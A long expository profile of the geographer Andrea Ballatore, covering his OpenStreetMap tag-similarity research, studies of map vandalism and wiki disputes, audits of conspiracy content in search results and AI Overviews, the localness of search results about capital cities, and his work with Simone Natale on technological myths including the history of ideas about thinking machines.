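# Andrea Ballatore: from geographic information science to digital culture

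## Dublin and Santa Barbara: teaching computers what map data mean (to 2016)

Andrea Ballatore is a geographic data scientist who studies how digital media represent places and culture. He is Senior Lecturer in Cultural Data Science in the Department of Digital Humanities at King's College London. His publications include algorithms for comparing map labels, studies of search engines, a geography of British museums and, with the media historian Simone Natale, a history of the idea that computers can think.

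By 2014 Ballatore was already studying public beliefs about technology, which may seem an odd subject for a geographer. Birkbeck's staff page, *Dr Andrea Ballatore*, lists publications from that year on the meaning of geographic terms, on the "myth" of the Digital Earth (a proposed virtual model of the whole planet) and, with Natale, on digital utopianism in Italy's Five Star Movement, a political party. His map research partly led him to this subject. Volunteers who build a map together have to agree on what their words mean, and over a few years he went from measuring those words to studying the people who argue about them, which is fairly close to studying the beliefs a wider public shares about a technology.

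Ballatore worked as a software engineer in Italy and Ireland, and completed his doctorate at University College Dublin in 2013. He lectured in the computer science department of the National University of Ireland, Maynooth, then moved to California, where he was a postdoctoral researcher and research coordinator at the Center for Spatial Studies in Santa Barbara. Birkbeck's seminar notice *Andrea Ballatore speaking at The University of Nottingham* dates his time there to 2014 and 2015. In 2016 he became a lecturer at Birkbeck, University of London.

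His two London employers describe his doctorate differently. King's College London's *Dr Andrea Ballatore FRGS, FHEA* gives the field as computer science, with a focus on spatial user-generated content, while Birkbeck gives it as geographic information science. Most likely King's names the school and Birkbeck the subject. The main paper of his doctoral years, Ballatore, Bertolotto and Wilson (2012), *Geographic Knowledge Extraction and Semantic Similarity in OpenStreetMap*, lists his address as Dublin's School of Computer Science and Informatics, but its subject is a problem that geographic information scientists had been working on for a decade.

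### Labels that anyone can invent

A geographic information system (GIS) is software for storing, analysing and displaying data tied to locations. Geographic information science, or GIScience, is the study of how such data represent the world, how programs process them and how people understand them. For most of the history of mapping, experts in agencies and companies made map data in private. In 2007 the geographer Michael Goodchild coined the term "volunteered geographic information" for the geographic data that members of the public had begun to contribute online.

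The leading example is OpenStreetMap, a free map of the world that volunteers have been drawing since 2004. By August 2012 it had about 453,000 contributors and 1.2 billion mapped points. Contributors draw a shape or place a point, then attach "tags" describing it. Each tag has a key and a value, so a university campus is an outline tagged amenity=university. Contributors propose and define tags on the project's wiki, but anyone who needs a new one can just start using it.

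According to Ballatore, Bertolotto and Wilson's *Linking Geographic Vocabularies through WordNet* (2014), the founders chose this openness because they thought a single scheme covering all geography was unrealistic. They also expected a loose scheme to leave room for experiment and attract non-experts. But the openness led to ambiguity and a growing number of near-synonyms.

The ambiguity is mostly a nuisance for people, who can see that a school is more like a university than a fountain. A program has only the tags, and all three are values of the key "amenity", along with more than 150 others. Concepts with a good deal in common can also have different keys, as with landuse=garages and amenity=parking. A program therefore needs a measure of semantic similarity, a number (usually between 0 and 1) for how close two concepts are in meaning. It could use this measure to return near matches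 in a search or to merge two datasets with different vocabularies.

### Getting meaning out of links

The standard ways of computing such a number did not work on OpenStreetMap. One family of methods counts the steps between two concepts in a hierarchy, but OpenStreetMap's tag hierarchy is so shallow that most concepts are two steps apart, as in going from "sauna" up to "amenity" and down to "bench". Another compares lists of each concept's parts, functions and attributes, which experts have to write and OpenStreetMap did not have.

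Ballatore, Michela Bertolotto at Dublin and David Wilson at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte used the OpenStreetMap wiki, where contributors explaining one tag usually link to others. They wrote a crawler that went through the site's roughly 30,000 pages, picked out the 5,500 or so that describe keys and tags, and recorded every link. This produced the OSM Semantic Network, a graph whose nodes are mostly keys and tags and whose edges are the links between them. The version of 1 February 2012 had 6,467 nodes, including 1,503 keys and 2,047 tags. The paper gives a total of 28,807 edges, though its counts by type add up to 25,807. About 13,000 of the edges are ordinary hyperlinks.

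To get from links to similarity, the team borrowed an idea from the study of scientific literature. In 1973 Henry Small proposed that two papers are alike if other papers often cite them together. This is co-citation. In 2002 Glen Jeh and Jennifer Widom made the idea recursive with an algorithm they named SimRank, in which two things are alike if *similar* things refer to them. A later algorithm, P-Rank, adds the opposite direction, so that two things are also alike if they refer to similar things. The paper writes P-Rank as

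$$R_k = C\left(\lambda\, T_i R_{k-1} T_i' + (1-\lambda)\, T_o R_{k-1} T_o'\right) + \Theta$$

Here $R_k$ is a table of the similarity between every pair of tags after $k$ rounds of calculation. In the starting table, each tag has similarity 1 with itself and 0 with every other tag. The matrices $T_i$ and $T_o$ carry similarity along incoming and outgoing links, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The decay factor $C$, between 0 and 1, determines how much similarity remains after each step. $\Theta$ only resets each tag's similarity with itself to 1.

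With $\lambda = 1$ only incoming links count, and the formula reduces to SimRank. For two different tags $a$ and $b$, where $I(a)$ is the set of pages that link to $a$, it then comes to

$$s(a,b) = \frac{C}{|I(a)|\,|I(b)|} \sum_{i \in I(a)} \sum_{j \in I(b)} s(i,j)$$

The similarity of $a$ and $b$ is the average similarity between each page that links to $a$ and each page that links to $b$, scaled down by the factor $C$.

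An invented example shows what the recursion adds. Suppose only the pages "restaurant" and "terrace" link to "café", and only "restaurant" and "beer garden" link to "pub". Set $C$ to 0.9. Of the four pairs of linking pages, only "restaurant" paired with itself has a similarity above 0 in the first round, and that similarity is 1. The similarity of café and pub is therefore 0.9 × 1/4, or 0.225. Now suppose also that a page on outdoor seating is the only one that links to "terrace" and to "beer garden". Those two get a similarity of 0.9 in the first round, which raises the score for café and pub in the second round to 0.9 × (1 + 0.9)/4, or about 0.43. Plain co-citation would count only the shared restaurant page. A "fountain" tag whose single incoming link comes from an unconnected page would still score 0 against both.

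### Checking the numbers against people

A similarity score is useful only if it roughly matches what people think, so Ballatore and colleagues tested theirs against rankings that Andrea Rodríguez and Max Egenhofer had collected from 72 students. Each question named a target such as "stadium" and asked the students to order ten or eleven other concepts by their similarity to it. Of the 33 concepts, 29 had a good equivalent among the OpenStreetMap tags. The team ran P-Rank with 550 combinations of settings and compared its orderings with the students' on five questions. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated.

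| Method | Links that count | Rounds | Mean correlation with students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling | outgoing | 1 | .55 |
| Amsler | both | 1 | .67 |
| Co-citation | incoming | 1 | .72 |
| Reverse SimRank (C = .9) | outgoing | 10 | .57 |
| P-Rank, evenly balanced (C = .9) | both | 10 | .76 |
| SimRank (C = .9) | incoming | 10 | .85 |

Incoming links carry most of the information about similarity, because people mention similar things together more reliably than they link from similar things to a common third. For example, the wiki's page on riverbanks links to both "river" and "stream", but of those two pages only "river" links back.

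The .85 is a good result for a method that ignores all the words on the page. Rodríguez and Egenhofer's own measure, which uses descriptions carefully encoded by experts, averaged .89 on the same questions. But the .85 is the best of 550 settings, chosen and scored on the same five small sets of rankings, so a fresh test might well give a lower correlation. The correlation rose steadily as the settings moved towards the winning combination, which makes a fluke less likely. Agreement varied by topic, from .95 for "travelway" down to .70 for "lake".

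Twenty-nine concepts is not many, and the team went on to build a larger test dataset. In *An Evaluative Baseline for Geo-Semantic Relatedness and Similarity*, Ballatore, Bertolotto and Wilson (2014) also wanted to separate similarity from relatedness, which earlier datasets often conflated. A bus and a train are similar because both are means of transport, while a bus and a road are related because they occur together, even though they are not alike.

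The researchers picked 400 clear and culturally neutral terms from OpenStreetMap and tested random pairs on 12 graduate students in Dublin. Most random pairs were unrelated, so the final survey combined 16 pairs that the students had rated high, 18 from the middle and 16 drawn at random to fill the low end, for a total of 50 pairs covering 97 terms. In February 2012 the team advertised the survey on OpenStreetMap and GIS forums. Each volunteer rated all 50 pairs from 1 to 5 for either relatedness or similarity, because the students had found rating pairs for both confusing.

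Of the 305 people who responded, the researchers kept 203. They dropped all 97 non-native speakers of English, whose answers agreed much less with one another. (An Italian may take "factory" to mean a farm, which is *fattoria* in Italian.) They also dropped three people who had not finished and two who had apparently answered at random. Of the rest, 81 rated relatedness and 122 rated similarity. Indices of agreement between raters ranged from .61 to .67, about the same as in comparable surveys. The raters distinguished relatedness from similarity. On a scale from 0 to 1, "sea" and "island" scored .74 for relatedness but only .40 for similarity, while "motel" and "hotel" scored at least .90 on both.

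The dataset also provides a sensible ceiling for algorithms, which can't reasonably be expected to do better than the best human rater. The rater closest to the group average correlated with it at .92 for relatedness and .93 for similarity. Of the 203 raters, 165 were men and 153 were European. The team had recruited them where map enthusiasts gather, so a measure that scores well on this dataset matches the intuitions of people who already think about maps a lot.

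In *Computing the semantic similarity of geographic terms using volunteered lexical definitions*, Ballatore, Wilson and Bertolotto (2013) used the definitions that contributors write for their tags to capture what the links left out. In *A Structural-Lexical Measure of Semantic Similarity for Geo-Knowledge Graphs*, they then combined evidence from the network with evidence from the definitions. According to OpenStreetMap Wiki's *OSM Semantic Network*, the network's live query service is offline indefinitely, but the data can still be downloaded. The problem is still current. *WorldKG* (2021), a much larger effort that sorts over 100 million OpenStreetMap entities into 1,176 classes, cites the 2012 paper.

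### The people behind the tags

All of this work uses the wiki as a source of data. In two later articles, Ballatore studied the people who write the wiki and draw the map, starting with those who damage the map.

OpenStreetMap lets anyone open an account and change the map at once. The navigation company TomTom, a commercial rival, warned in 2012 that such maps were "wide open to attack", while OpenStreetMap's founder, Steve Coast, thought malicious edits were among the least of the project's worries. Ballatore (2014), in *Defacing the map*, noted that both had a stake in the matter, and examined incidents that users had reported on the forums and mailing lists of OpenStreetMap and of WikiMapia, a similar commercial project. He defined "carto-vandalism" as an act that intentionally makes a map less useful to most of its users, and sorted the incidents by motive into six types.

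Some vandalism is play, as when bored or frustrated newcomers delete a river to see what the editing tool does. Some is ideological: during the Syrian war a WikiMapia user renamed the Assad family's village "home to monkeys". Fantasy vandals add invented towns or streets, and a few joke street names that Afghan students had entered in OpenStreetMap ended up in Apple Maps. Artistic vandals draw pictures with the polygon tool, and WikiMapia's users liked these enough to set aside a patch of the Atlantic as a gallery. There is little evidence for industrial sabotage. In the main case, the damage came from Google's network addresses, but contractors in India seem to have acted on their own. Vandalism also includes spam, such as tagging a nightclub as a tourist attraction.

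The study relied on reported incidents and did not count them by type, so it cannot settle whether TomTom or Coast was closer to the truth. It does show how hard it is to distinguish vandalism from legitimate editing. Intent is often impossible to establish, and mappers can disagree about whether a shop's web address is useful or spam. Moderators sometimes banned innocent people, and OSMPatrol, an early rule-based detector, flagged many edits by experienced contributors.

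Honest contributors disagree too. Ballatore studied this at Santa Barbara with the Maynooth computer scientist Peter Mooney in *Conceptualising the geographic world* (Ballatore and Mooney 2015). They analysed the wiki's full editing history from April 2005 to November 2012, which comprised 808,503 revisions by 16,420 people. The most active 1 per cent, about 160 contributors, had written 48.6 per cent of the words, and the least active 80 per cent had written 4.7 per cent. The similarity measure in the earlier work, which infers meaning from the English wiki's links, therefore largely reflects the habits of a few hundred people.

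To find the arguments, Ballatore and Mooney ranked 3,185 key and tag pages by five signs of dispute: the number of people who had edited the page, the number of revisions, the number of reversals, the amount of text later removed, and the number of days on which someone had worked on it. They gave equal weight to each page and its discussion page, then took the top 25 (the road key, "highway", came first) and read about 162,000 words of debate. Where an official standard existed, as with country codes, contributors mostly adopted it without dispute. Ballatore and Mooney sorted the disagreements elsewhere into six types: ontology, cartography, culture and language, definitions, level of detail, and the overloading or duplication of terms.

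Many of the quarrels are about things that look simple, such as whether a London house that has become a hotel is a house or a hotel, or how much the map should record about a school, when one could go as far as the make of its windows. Language caused some of the most persistent problems, because the project had chosen British English for the whole world. An Italian *bar* is closer to an English café. *Trattoria*, *pizzeria* and *ristorante* all become "restaurant", which loses the difference between them. The tag highway=unclassified uses a British term for a particular kind of minor road, but most people elsewhere reasonably take it to mean a road that nobody has classified yet.

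Ballatore and Mooney describe the apparent consensus on the wiki as "an optical illusion", and doubt that any technical fix would remove the underlying disagreements. Contributors did find workable compromises. For administrative boundaries, they agreed on numbered levels, so that level 6 is a county in the United Kingdom, a *provincia* in Italy and a district in Japan. For roads, they first tried to fit every country into one classification, and when that failed, they wrote a table of national equivalents.

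## Birkbeck and the search engine studies (2015–2021)

Ballatore joined Birkbeck's Department of Geography in 2016 as a lecturer in GIScience and was Lecturer in Geographic Data Science by the time he left in 2021. He also coordinated the Geo-Analytics and Modelling Group and worked on the Mapping Museums project. His early plans stayed close to his Dublin work. Birkbeck advertised a May 2016 seminar talk on searching for similar places in large datasets, detecting emotions in travel blogs and recording people's mental maps.

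In his main studies of this period, Ballatore asked who produces what people read online about places and disputed topics. On OpenStreetMap's wiki, he could answer this by counting edits. The question is harder to answer for a search engine, because anyone with a website may be a contributor and a company's ranking system determines which sites readers see. In a profile for King's College London, his next employer, he described his main interest as how web maps and search engines change people's understanding of places, and how the places change in turn.

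### Google as an editor

Ballatore published the first of these studies, *Google chemtrails*, in July 2015, before he moved to London. The title refers to the belief that the trails behind aircraft are part of a secret programme to alter the weather or climate. Ballatore (2015) proposed treating search engines as editorial products with biases of their own. Much as a newspaper editor chooses what goes on the front page, a search company chooses, through its ranking rules, which ten or so pages out of millions come first, and few people look any further. Google has usually answered criticism by stressing that its algorithms are neutral. If ranking is a kind of editing, however, researchers can study it much as they study the press, by sampling the output and classifying it. A study that does this with chosen queries is called a search engine audit.

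Search results are harder to sample than a newspaper's fixed editions because they vary with the searcher's location and from day to day. Ballatore designed his method to reduce both effects. In general, researchers can do this by sending the same queries from several places, or through a network such as Tor that hides the sender's location, and by repeating them over time.

Von Nordheim, Bettels-Schwabbauer and colleagues (2023) cite Ballatore's paper and reuse its coding scheme in *The different worlds of Google*. They searched on ten days and found that, on average, about 10 per cent of the results changed from one day to the next. They kept only the pages that came up on at least five of the days, and did not remove the effect of location because they wanted to compare countries.

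Ballatore tested his method on 15 well-known conspiracy theories, using Google and Bing. He classified the pages by type of source and by whether they promoted the theory, debunked it or were neutral. Von Nordheim and colleagues report that 48.4 per cent of his Google results were conspiratorial, 33.1 per cent debunking and 14.1 per cent neutral, which leaves about 4 per cent outside the three categories. Blogs and social media were especially likely to promote a theory. Searches about vaccines and autism returned the least conspiratorial content. Ballatore concluded that search engines give fringe views a lot of visibility and are an "imperfect, and yet useful mirror of society".

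The 2015 figures don't show whether Google was reflecting what was on the web or making editorial choices. Conspiratorial pages might rank high because many people write them, link to them and look for them, or because Google had not pushed them down. The figures also don't show how many people read the pages, let alone believed them. It is also unclear what share of the results such pages should have. Someone who searches for a conspiracy theory by name may well want to read what its supporters say, and a search engine that hides their pages is suppressing a controversy. Ballatore presented his method as a way to inform this debate, which a count of pages cannot settle.

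### The same searches six years later

Google's results changed substantially over the next six years, which is fairly good evidence for the view of the search engine as an editor. In *Where the Earth is flat and 9/11 is an inside job*, Urman, Makhortykh and colleagues (2021) used automated browsers to send six queries to five search engines from California, Ohio and London in March and May 2021. They coded 375 different pages by hand. Google returned almost nothing that promoted a conspiracy theory, apart from a few results for "new world order" in May. For "flat earth" and "illuminati", between 25 and 50 per cent of the results on Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo promoted the theory, and the share on the Russian engine Yandex was higher.

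All five engines had much the same web to draw on, so what people publish can't explain the gap. Urman and colleagues attribute it to Google's efforts to reduce misinformation, and note that its guidelines for the people who rate its results discuss 9/11 conspiracy theories. They wrote that they knew of no earlier systematic analysis, so they had apparently missed Ballatore's. *Googling the Big Lie* (2024), an audit from mid-March 2021, found that Google also did better than Bing and DuckDuckGo on claims that the 2020 US presidential election had been stolen.

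The results of von Nordheim and colleagues can be compared more directly with those from 2015. In August and September 2021 they searched Google in 12 countries for 11 theories, in each country's own language, and coded 1,259 links from the first page of results. The table compares their results for four of those countries with Ballatore's. The 2021 neutral column combines several kinds of page that the researchers counted separately, including satire and pages on unrelated subjects.

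| Google results | Promoting | Debunking | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballatore, 2015 | 48.4% | 33.1% | 14.1% |
| Von Nordheim and colleagues, Australia, 2021 | 5% | 38% | 54% |
| Ghana, 2021 | 12% | 38% | 46% |
| Romania, 2021 | 26% | 20% | 52% |
| Serbia, 2021 | 30% | 19% | 51% |

The size of the fall is uncertain because the lists of theories differ, and the exact meaning of "neutral" probably does too. But a drop from 48 per cent to 5 or 12 per cent for searches in English is too large to be explained by coding alone. Neutral pages mostly replaced the conspiratorial ones, while debunking rose very little, even in Australia. Urman and colleagues similarly found that Google had about as much debunking as its rivals but more pages that did not mention conspiracy theories at all.

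The type of source seems to be the main reason. Von Nordheim and colleagues found far fewer blogs and social media pages than Ballatore had, and suggested that Google had begun to favour large websites. In their data, the type of source accounted for 67 per cent of what their statistical model could explain about whether a page promoted a theory, compared with 21 per cent for the choice of theory and 12 per cent for the country. More than a third of social media links promoted the theory in question, while no links to public broadcasters did.

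Google's results in Serbia and Romania were not cleaned up in the same way. Across the 12 countries, the share of conspiratorial results was lower where democracy was stronger (a correlation of −.68), the press freer (−.64) and perceived corruption lower (−.65). The correlation with income per head was weaker, at −.42, and could easily be chance with so few countries. Google has less reason to spend money on a small advertising market, and languages with few speakers have fewer good pages to promote. Ballatore's figure is out of date for Google in English, but conspiratorial pages remained common in some other languages and on other search engines.

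### When the search engine writes the answer

Since 2024 Google has increasingly placed an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above its list of links. According to *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), which draws on 24,000 queries in 243 countries, these summaries spread from 7 countries in 2024 to 229 in 2025. France, Turkey, China and Cuba were among the exceptions. The share of Covid searches answered by AI rose from about 1 per cent in 2024 to over 66 per cent a year later. Such a rise reflects a company's decision about what readers should see, as Ballatore had argued about ranking.

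In *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (September 2026), Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam described an audit of these summaries based on a week of searches that January. The audit returned to chemtrails and compared them with a newer theory, that "15-minute cities" (a planning idea in which daily needs are close to home) are a plot to monitor and control residents. For each topic they used both neutral queries and ones a believer might type, such as "15 minute city segregation". The queries for an earlier paper on chemtrails alone, *Search engine responses to conspiratorial search practices* (2025), drew on sources including Google Trends, Instagram hashtags and websites that promote the theory, according to conference notes on Snurb.info.

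The AI Overviews generally rejected the chemtrails theory, though often by doing little more than labelling it "misinformation". They handled 15-minute cities less well, with 12.5 per cent of summaries on the topic presenting false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. Loaded wording in the queries also produced noticeably different summaries, whereas in *Googling the Big Lie* more ideological queries had not returned a higher share of conspiratorial links. This difference may not be due to AI, since the audits differ in topic, date and method, but anyone auditing AI answers should test several phrasings of each question.

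Kasianenko and colleagues also write that researchers criticised Google over chemtrails in 2015 and that the company responded by demoting the offending results. They don't name the researchers. The date and subject fit Ballatore's paper, but that match is not enough to credit him with the change.

The idea of the search engine as editor has now come up in court. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) describes a preliminary ruling in Germany that barred Google from spreading false claims, made in its AI Overviews, that linked two Munich publishers to scams. Google has long denied that it is a publisher, but that position is harder to maintain when its own software writes the text.

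### Who writes about a capital city

Ballatore studied search results about places as well as disputed topics. For the work on places, he collaborated with Mark Graham, a geographer at the Oxford Internet Institute, and the computer scientist Shilad Sen. In *Digital hegemonies* (2017), they collected Google results for 188 capital cities from different national versions of the search engine to find out which countries produce their own descriptions and which are described by others. To measure this, they devised an indicator of localness, the degree to which search results about a place come from that place's own country.

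Localness is the share of search results that come from the country where the place is located. In an invented search for "Accra", the capital of Ghana, three of the ten results come from Ghanaian sites, four from American ones, two from British ones and one from a German one. Localness is then 0.3, and the American share is 0.4. If one of the American results is Wikipedia, which is based in the United States but has authors all over the world, leaving it out gives Ghana and the United States three results each out of nine.

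The order of the results matters too, because people pay most attention to the top of the page. Suppose the first result counts fully, the second counts half, the third a third, and so on. Localness then rises to about 0.63 if the three Ghanaian sites are at the top of the ten results, and falls to about 0.11 if they are at the bottom.

Rich, well-connected countries had much more local content in the search results than poor ones. In *Digital Hegemonies*, a summary on his research group's site, Graham (2017) reports that for 61 countries the United States supplied over half of the first page of results. It remained dominant even when Wikipedia was excluded. France had a smaller sphere of influence, mostly in Africa, and Russia had a visible effect only on results about Kyrgyzstan. Only eight African countries had a majority of local results.

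Tanzania was among the few low-income countries where most results were local, yet Graham also cites it as a place where people see far less local content than Americans or Germans do. The two claims are compatible because American results about American places are almost entirely American. Graham considers that a separate problem, since users in the United States rarely see how outsiders describe their country. For poorer countries, he objects that the outside sources come almost entirely from the rich world. The results for Accra came from six countries, five of them in the Global North.

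Ballatore, Graham and Sen then looked for national characteristics that predict localness. The strongest predictor was publishing, for which they used data on scientific papers as a stand-in; wealth and internet connections were not enough. A country's h-index predicted localness better than its number of papers. An h-index of 300 means that 300 of the country's papers have at least 300 citations each. Graham suggests that societies which produce good research also tend to produce visible web pages. He adds that Google favours pages with many links from other pages, so a country whose pages have few such links has trouble becoming visible.

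This is a correlation, and a country's h-index tends to be higher if the country is large, has old universities or has scholars who write in English, any of which could also help its websites. Language might also affect the search results. One of the article's maps, reproduced in Dempsey's *Digital Hegemony*, shows results for queries in English, which naturally favour pages in English. A stronger test would follow the same countries for several years to see whether localness rises after research does. The negative finding is more secure. If wealth and internet connections don't predict localness well, faster internet alone probably won't make a country's own websites the main source of search results about it.

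Graham sets out other limits of the data. Capitals are not typical places, and they probably attract more foreign guidebooks and news reports than provincial towns do. Some results were volatile. The indicator also measures only what Google offered, not what users did with the results.

Foreign content can help searchers. Ghana was the poorest country in von Nordheim and colleagues' sample, yet its share of conspiratorial results was less than half of Serbia's. They tentatively suggest that Ghanaians searching in English benefit from good material written in richer English-speaking countries. An Australian fact-check about the shape of the Earth serves a reader in Accra well, but it's less clear that an American travel site can replace a Ghanaian account of the city.

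### Los Angeles and the chatbots

National averages hide differences within countries and cities. In *Los Angeles as a digital place*, Ballatore and De Sabbata (2020) studied these differences across Los Angeles County, using about 685,000 tweets with locations, 9,700 Wikipedia pages, 4 million OpenStreetMap objects and 180,000 venues from Foursquare, an app for finding and rating places. They compared the amount of data in each census tract, a small area used for population statistics, with residents' age, ethnicity, income, education and deprivation.

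Each platform had its own geography, so a researcher who used only one to represent the city would get a picture peculiar to that platform. Population density, ethnicity, education and income explained the Twitter, OpenStreetMap and Foursquare data to a moderate extent, while Wikipedia's pattern was harder to explain. Unexpectedly, tweets tended to come from denser and more deprived areas. A tweet's location is where someone posted it, not necessarily where they live, so this doesn't show that poorer residents tweet more.

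Chatbots have similar gaps. In *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, Chen, Weng and Moro (2026) posed as 320 invented users and asked three models for restaurant recommendations in 304 neighbourhoods of five US cities. The models made up restaurants mostly where real ones had left fewer traces. Giving the models a verified list of venues stopped this, but they still left out many real places.

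Graham has since studied how ChatGPT represents places. For *The silicon gaze*, Kerche, Zook and Graham sent 20.3 million queries to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini between March and May 2025. Each query had the model choose between two places, for example whether Germany or Brazil has smarter people. The University of Oxford's *New study finds ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026) describes the result as a systematic preference for wealthier, Western regions. The model had to name one place, so it could not decline a silly question or call it a tie, and OpenAI has since released much stronger models. The direction of the bias is consistent with *Digital hegemonies*, although that 2017 study counted where pages came from rather than which places a model chose.

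Localness in the 2017 sense can't be calculated for a chatbot that answers without citing any pages, because there are no sources to count. In *Geography According to ChatGPT*, Janowicz, Mai and colleagues (2026) suggest examining instead whether models fall back on strong defaults and whether small changes of wording change the answer. They also ask whether harmless tasks, such as inventing personas, can add up to a distorted population, and whether a model that recalls a geographic principle understands it. Their three probes are exploratory and meant to start a discussion, so they do not establish whether chatbots describe the world more or less locally than Google did in 2017.

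## Technological myths and the arrival of AI in the work (2014–2023)

Although Ballatore trained in computer science, AI entered his publications through the history of media. In *Imagining the thinking machine* (2017), Simone Natale and Ballatore studied what scientists and journalists told the public about AI between 1950 and 1975. Natale had also written a book on Victorian spiritualism, and throughout their joint work the two were interested in how belief and doubt reinforce each other.

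By then they had already written together about the web and e-readers, and Ballatore had written alone about the Digital Earth. All of these studies treated popular ideas about a technology as myths, though not in the everyday sense of the word.

### Myths that can be true

A technological myth is a widely shared set of beliefs about a technology that shapes culture and action, whether or not the beliefs are true. The idea comes largely from the communication scholar Vincent Mosco, who wrote in 2004 that myths "are not true or false, but living or dead". A myth is alive as long as people repeat it and act on it, even if it has been proved wrong.

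Natale and Ballatore combine this with the sociologist David Bloor's 1976 principle of symmetry, which holds that the same kinds of causes should explain true and false beliefs. In the early decades of computing, researchers hoped to create a program that could beat a chess master, and a 1960 *New Scientist* item suggested that AI might help to cure cancer, because cancer could be seen as an error in a feedback system. Chess programs eventually succeeded, and Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a game in 1996, but the feedback theory did not lead to a cure. A historian who attributes the first hope to insight and the second to hype is using knowledge that nobody had at the time. A historian who follows the principle of symmetry examines the same things in both cases, such as who made the prediction, what they stood to gain and which stories their readers already knew.

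Natale and Ballatore's first case was the Five Star Movement, a political movement that the comedian Beppe Grillo and the web entrepreneur Gianroberto Casaleggio founded in 2009. It won about a quarter of the vote in Italy's 2013 election. For *The Web Will Kill Them All* (2014), Natale and Ballatore read the two leaders' books and Grillo's blog. Grillo and Casaleggio described the web as a single force with its own laws, which would bring direct democracy and sweep away newspapers, television and the established parties. They claimed that the parties were finished because they relied on dying media, and that the media were dying because the parties controlled them, so each claim supported the other. The movement acted on this by banning its elected members from television talk shows. Casaleggio also predicted that the web would dissolve all other media by 2015, which did not happen.

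The Digital Earth was closer to Ballatore's own field. In 1998 Al Gore, then US vice president, described a three-dimensional model of the planet full of data, in which a child with a headset could zoom in from space to a single tree, or go back through the history of France. *The myth of the Digital Earth between fragmentation and wholeness* (Ballatore, 2014) places the speech in an older tradition that includes the architect Buckminster Fuller's "geoscope", a 200-foot globe covered in light bulbs that would display data about the world. Ballatore reads these visions as sharing a dream of wholeness, in which divided societies, incompatible software and rival sciences come together and people live in harmony with nature. He thinks the dream can still inspire useful work, though it can't be fulfilled, because any model of the planet leaves things out and new technologies bring new divisions.

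Gore's project lost its federal funding by 2001, after George W. Bush took office. Companies later built virtual globes such as Google Earth, which realized part of the vision. A group of scientists pursued the rest through a journal, a society and a series of summits. One of them was the geographer Michael Goodchild, so Ballatore was writing about a myth that people in his own discipline were sustaining.

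In *E-Readers and the Death of the Book*, Ballatore and Natale (2016) examined predictions that e-books would end print. People had made similar predictions about film and radio when television arrived. The "disappearing medium" is therefore a recurring myth, which they think helps people make sense of change. In a popular version, *The myth of the disappearing book*, Natale and Ballatore also assured readers that print was in the best position to survive, but studying a myth can't by itself support that forecast. They later took a similar approach to AI.

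### The thinking machine in two magazines

Natale and Ballatore use "the AI myth" for the body of beliefs about digital computers as thinking machines. The myth is about strong AI, which they distinguish from weak AI, borrowing the distinction from the philosopher John Searle. They use "strong AI" to mean general, human-like machine intelligence and "weak AI" to mean specialised tools that imitate intelligence in specific tasks. Weak AI was already everywhere when they wrote, though mostly unnoticed.

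To study how the myth formed, they chose *Scientific American* and the British *New Scientist*, which scientists and engineers read widely and where researchers addressed readers outside their own speciality. They used the index of *Scientific American* to find 1,240 articles on AI and related subjects such as cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. They found about 600 more by going through every issue of *New Scientist* from its launch in 1956 to 1975. They then read about 100 articles from each magazine closely and found three patterns.

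The first is the borrowed analogy. Writers described computers in words taken from other fields, especially words for minds and living things, and those words kept their old associations. In 1971, for example, *New Scientist* ran the headline "Japanese Robot Has Real Feeling" about a robot with a sense of touch.

Writers also claimed that AI would soon do what it could not yet do. In the 1964 series "The World in 1984", one contributor wrote that within twenty years a single computer would "without doubt" be controlling traffic in the busier parts of cities.

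The last pattern is constant controversy, in which the doubters and the enthusiasts were sometimes the same people. As early as 1951, the physicist Louis Ridenour calculated that a vacuum-tube machine as complex as the brain would need a skyscraper to house it and Niagara Falls to power and cool it. A year later, he wrote an article about an automated chemical plant for the same magazine, and Natale and Ballatore list that article among the optimistic predictions.

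Natale and Ballatore use this material to challenge C. Dianne Martin, who argued in 1993, from opinion polls and newspaper articles, that journalists had taught the public to see computers as awesome brains while computer scientists tried to correct the exaggerations. They argue that researchers spread the same ideas, and their best evidence comes from articles that researchers signed. In 1950 W. Grey Walter suggested that the engineers who designed the great computers had copied their own brains without realising it. In 1955 the mathematician John Kemeny told readers of *Scientific American* that there was "no conclusive evidence for an essential gap between man and a machine".

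This corrects Martin on one point, since some scientists did promote the idea in public. It doesn't show that they were typical, or that they did as much as newspapers to spread it. Several of the livelier examples, including the robot with feelings, come from unsigned news items, which fit Martin's account at least as well. Donald Michie, who directed the Department of Machine Intelligence at Edinburgh, thought that better ways of representing chess knowledge could have great consequences, but even he warned in the same article that no single technique would work magic.

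The sample has other limits. Natale and Ballatore call it "far from comprehensive" and concede that nobody can say exactly who read the two magazines, both in English, over 25 years. They considered *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing journal, but found too little relevant material in it. That is surprising, because in 1966 it published Joseph Weizenbaum's description of ELIZA, a chat program that imitated a psychotherapist. The journal is also a good place to find out what computer scientists were telling one another, which matters for the dispute with Martin.

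They also give no counts, so a reader can't tell whether a pattern appears in 20 of the 200 articles or in 150, or whether it became more common. They did not read a matching set of articles about another technology, such as nuclear power or space travel. They acknowledge that analogies are common throughout science, as are promises about the future in new fields. Without a comparison, the first two patterns may mostly describe how magazines of the time wrote about any exciting research.

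### Winters, summers and parapsychology

Controversy is the most distinctive of the three patterns, and Ballatore and Natale made it the centre of their next work on AI. They wrote about it in *Fallimenti, controversie e il mito tecnologico dell'Intelligenza Artificiale* (Ballatore and Natale, 2018), for an Italian book on digital failures. An updated English version, *Technological failures, controversies and the myth of AI* (Ballatore and Natale, 2023), appeared in a handbook of critical AI studies.

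Historians usually describe AI as going through summers and winters. In the 1950s and 1960s, successes with games and mathematical problems attracted money and bold predictions. The programs then proved hard to use outside the laboratory, and from 1974 the main funders cut back. For about a decade, many researchers avoided the term "AI" and called their work machine learning or pattern recognition. Expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists, brought another summer in the 1980s, and deep learning brought a later one. The consulting firm Gartner has popularised a general version of this story, the "hype cycle", in which enthusiasm for any new technology peaks and then slumps.

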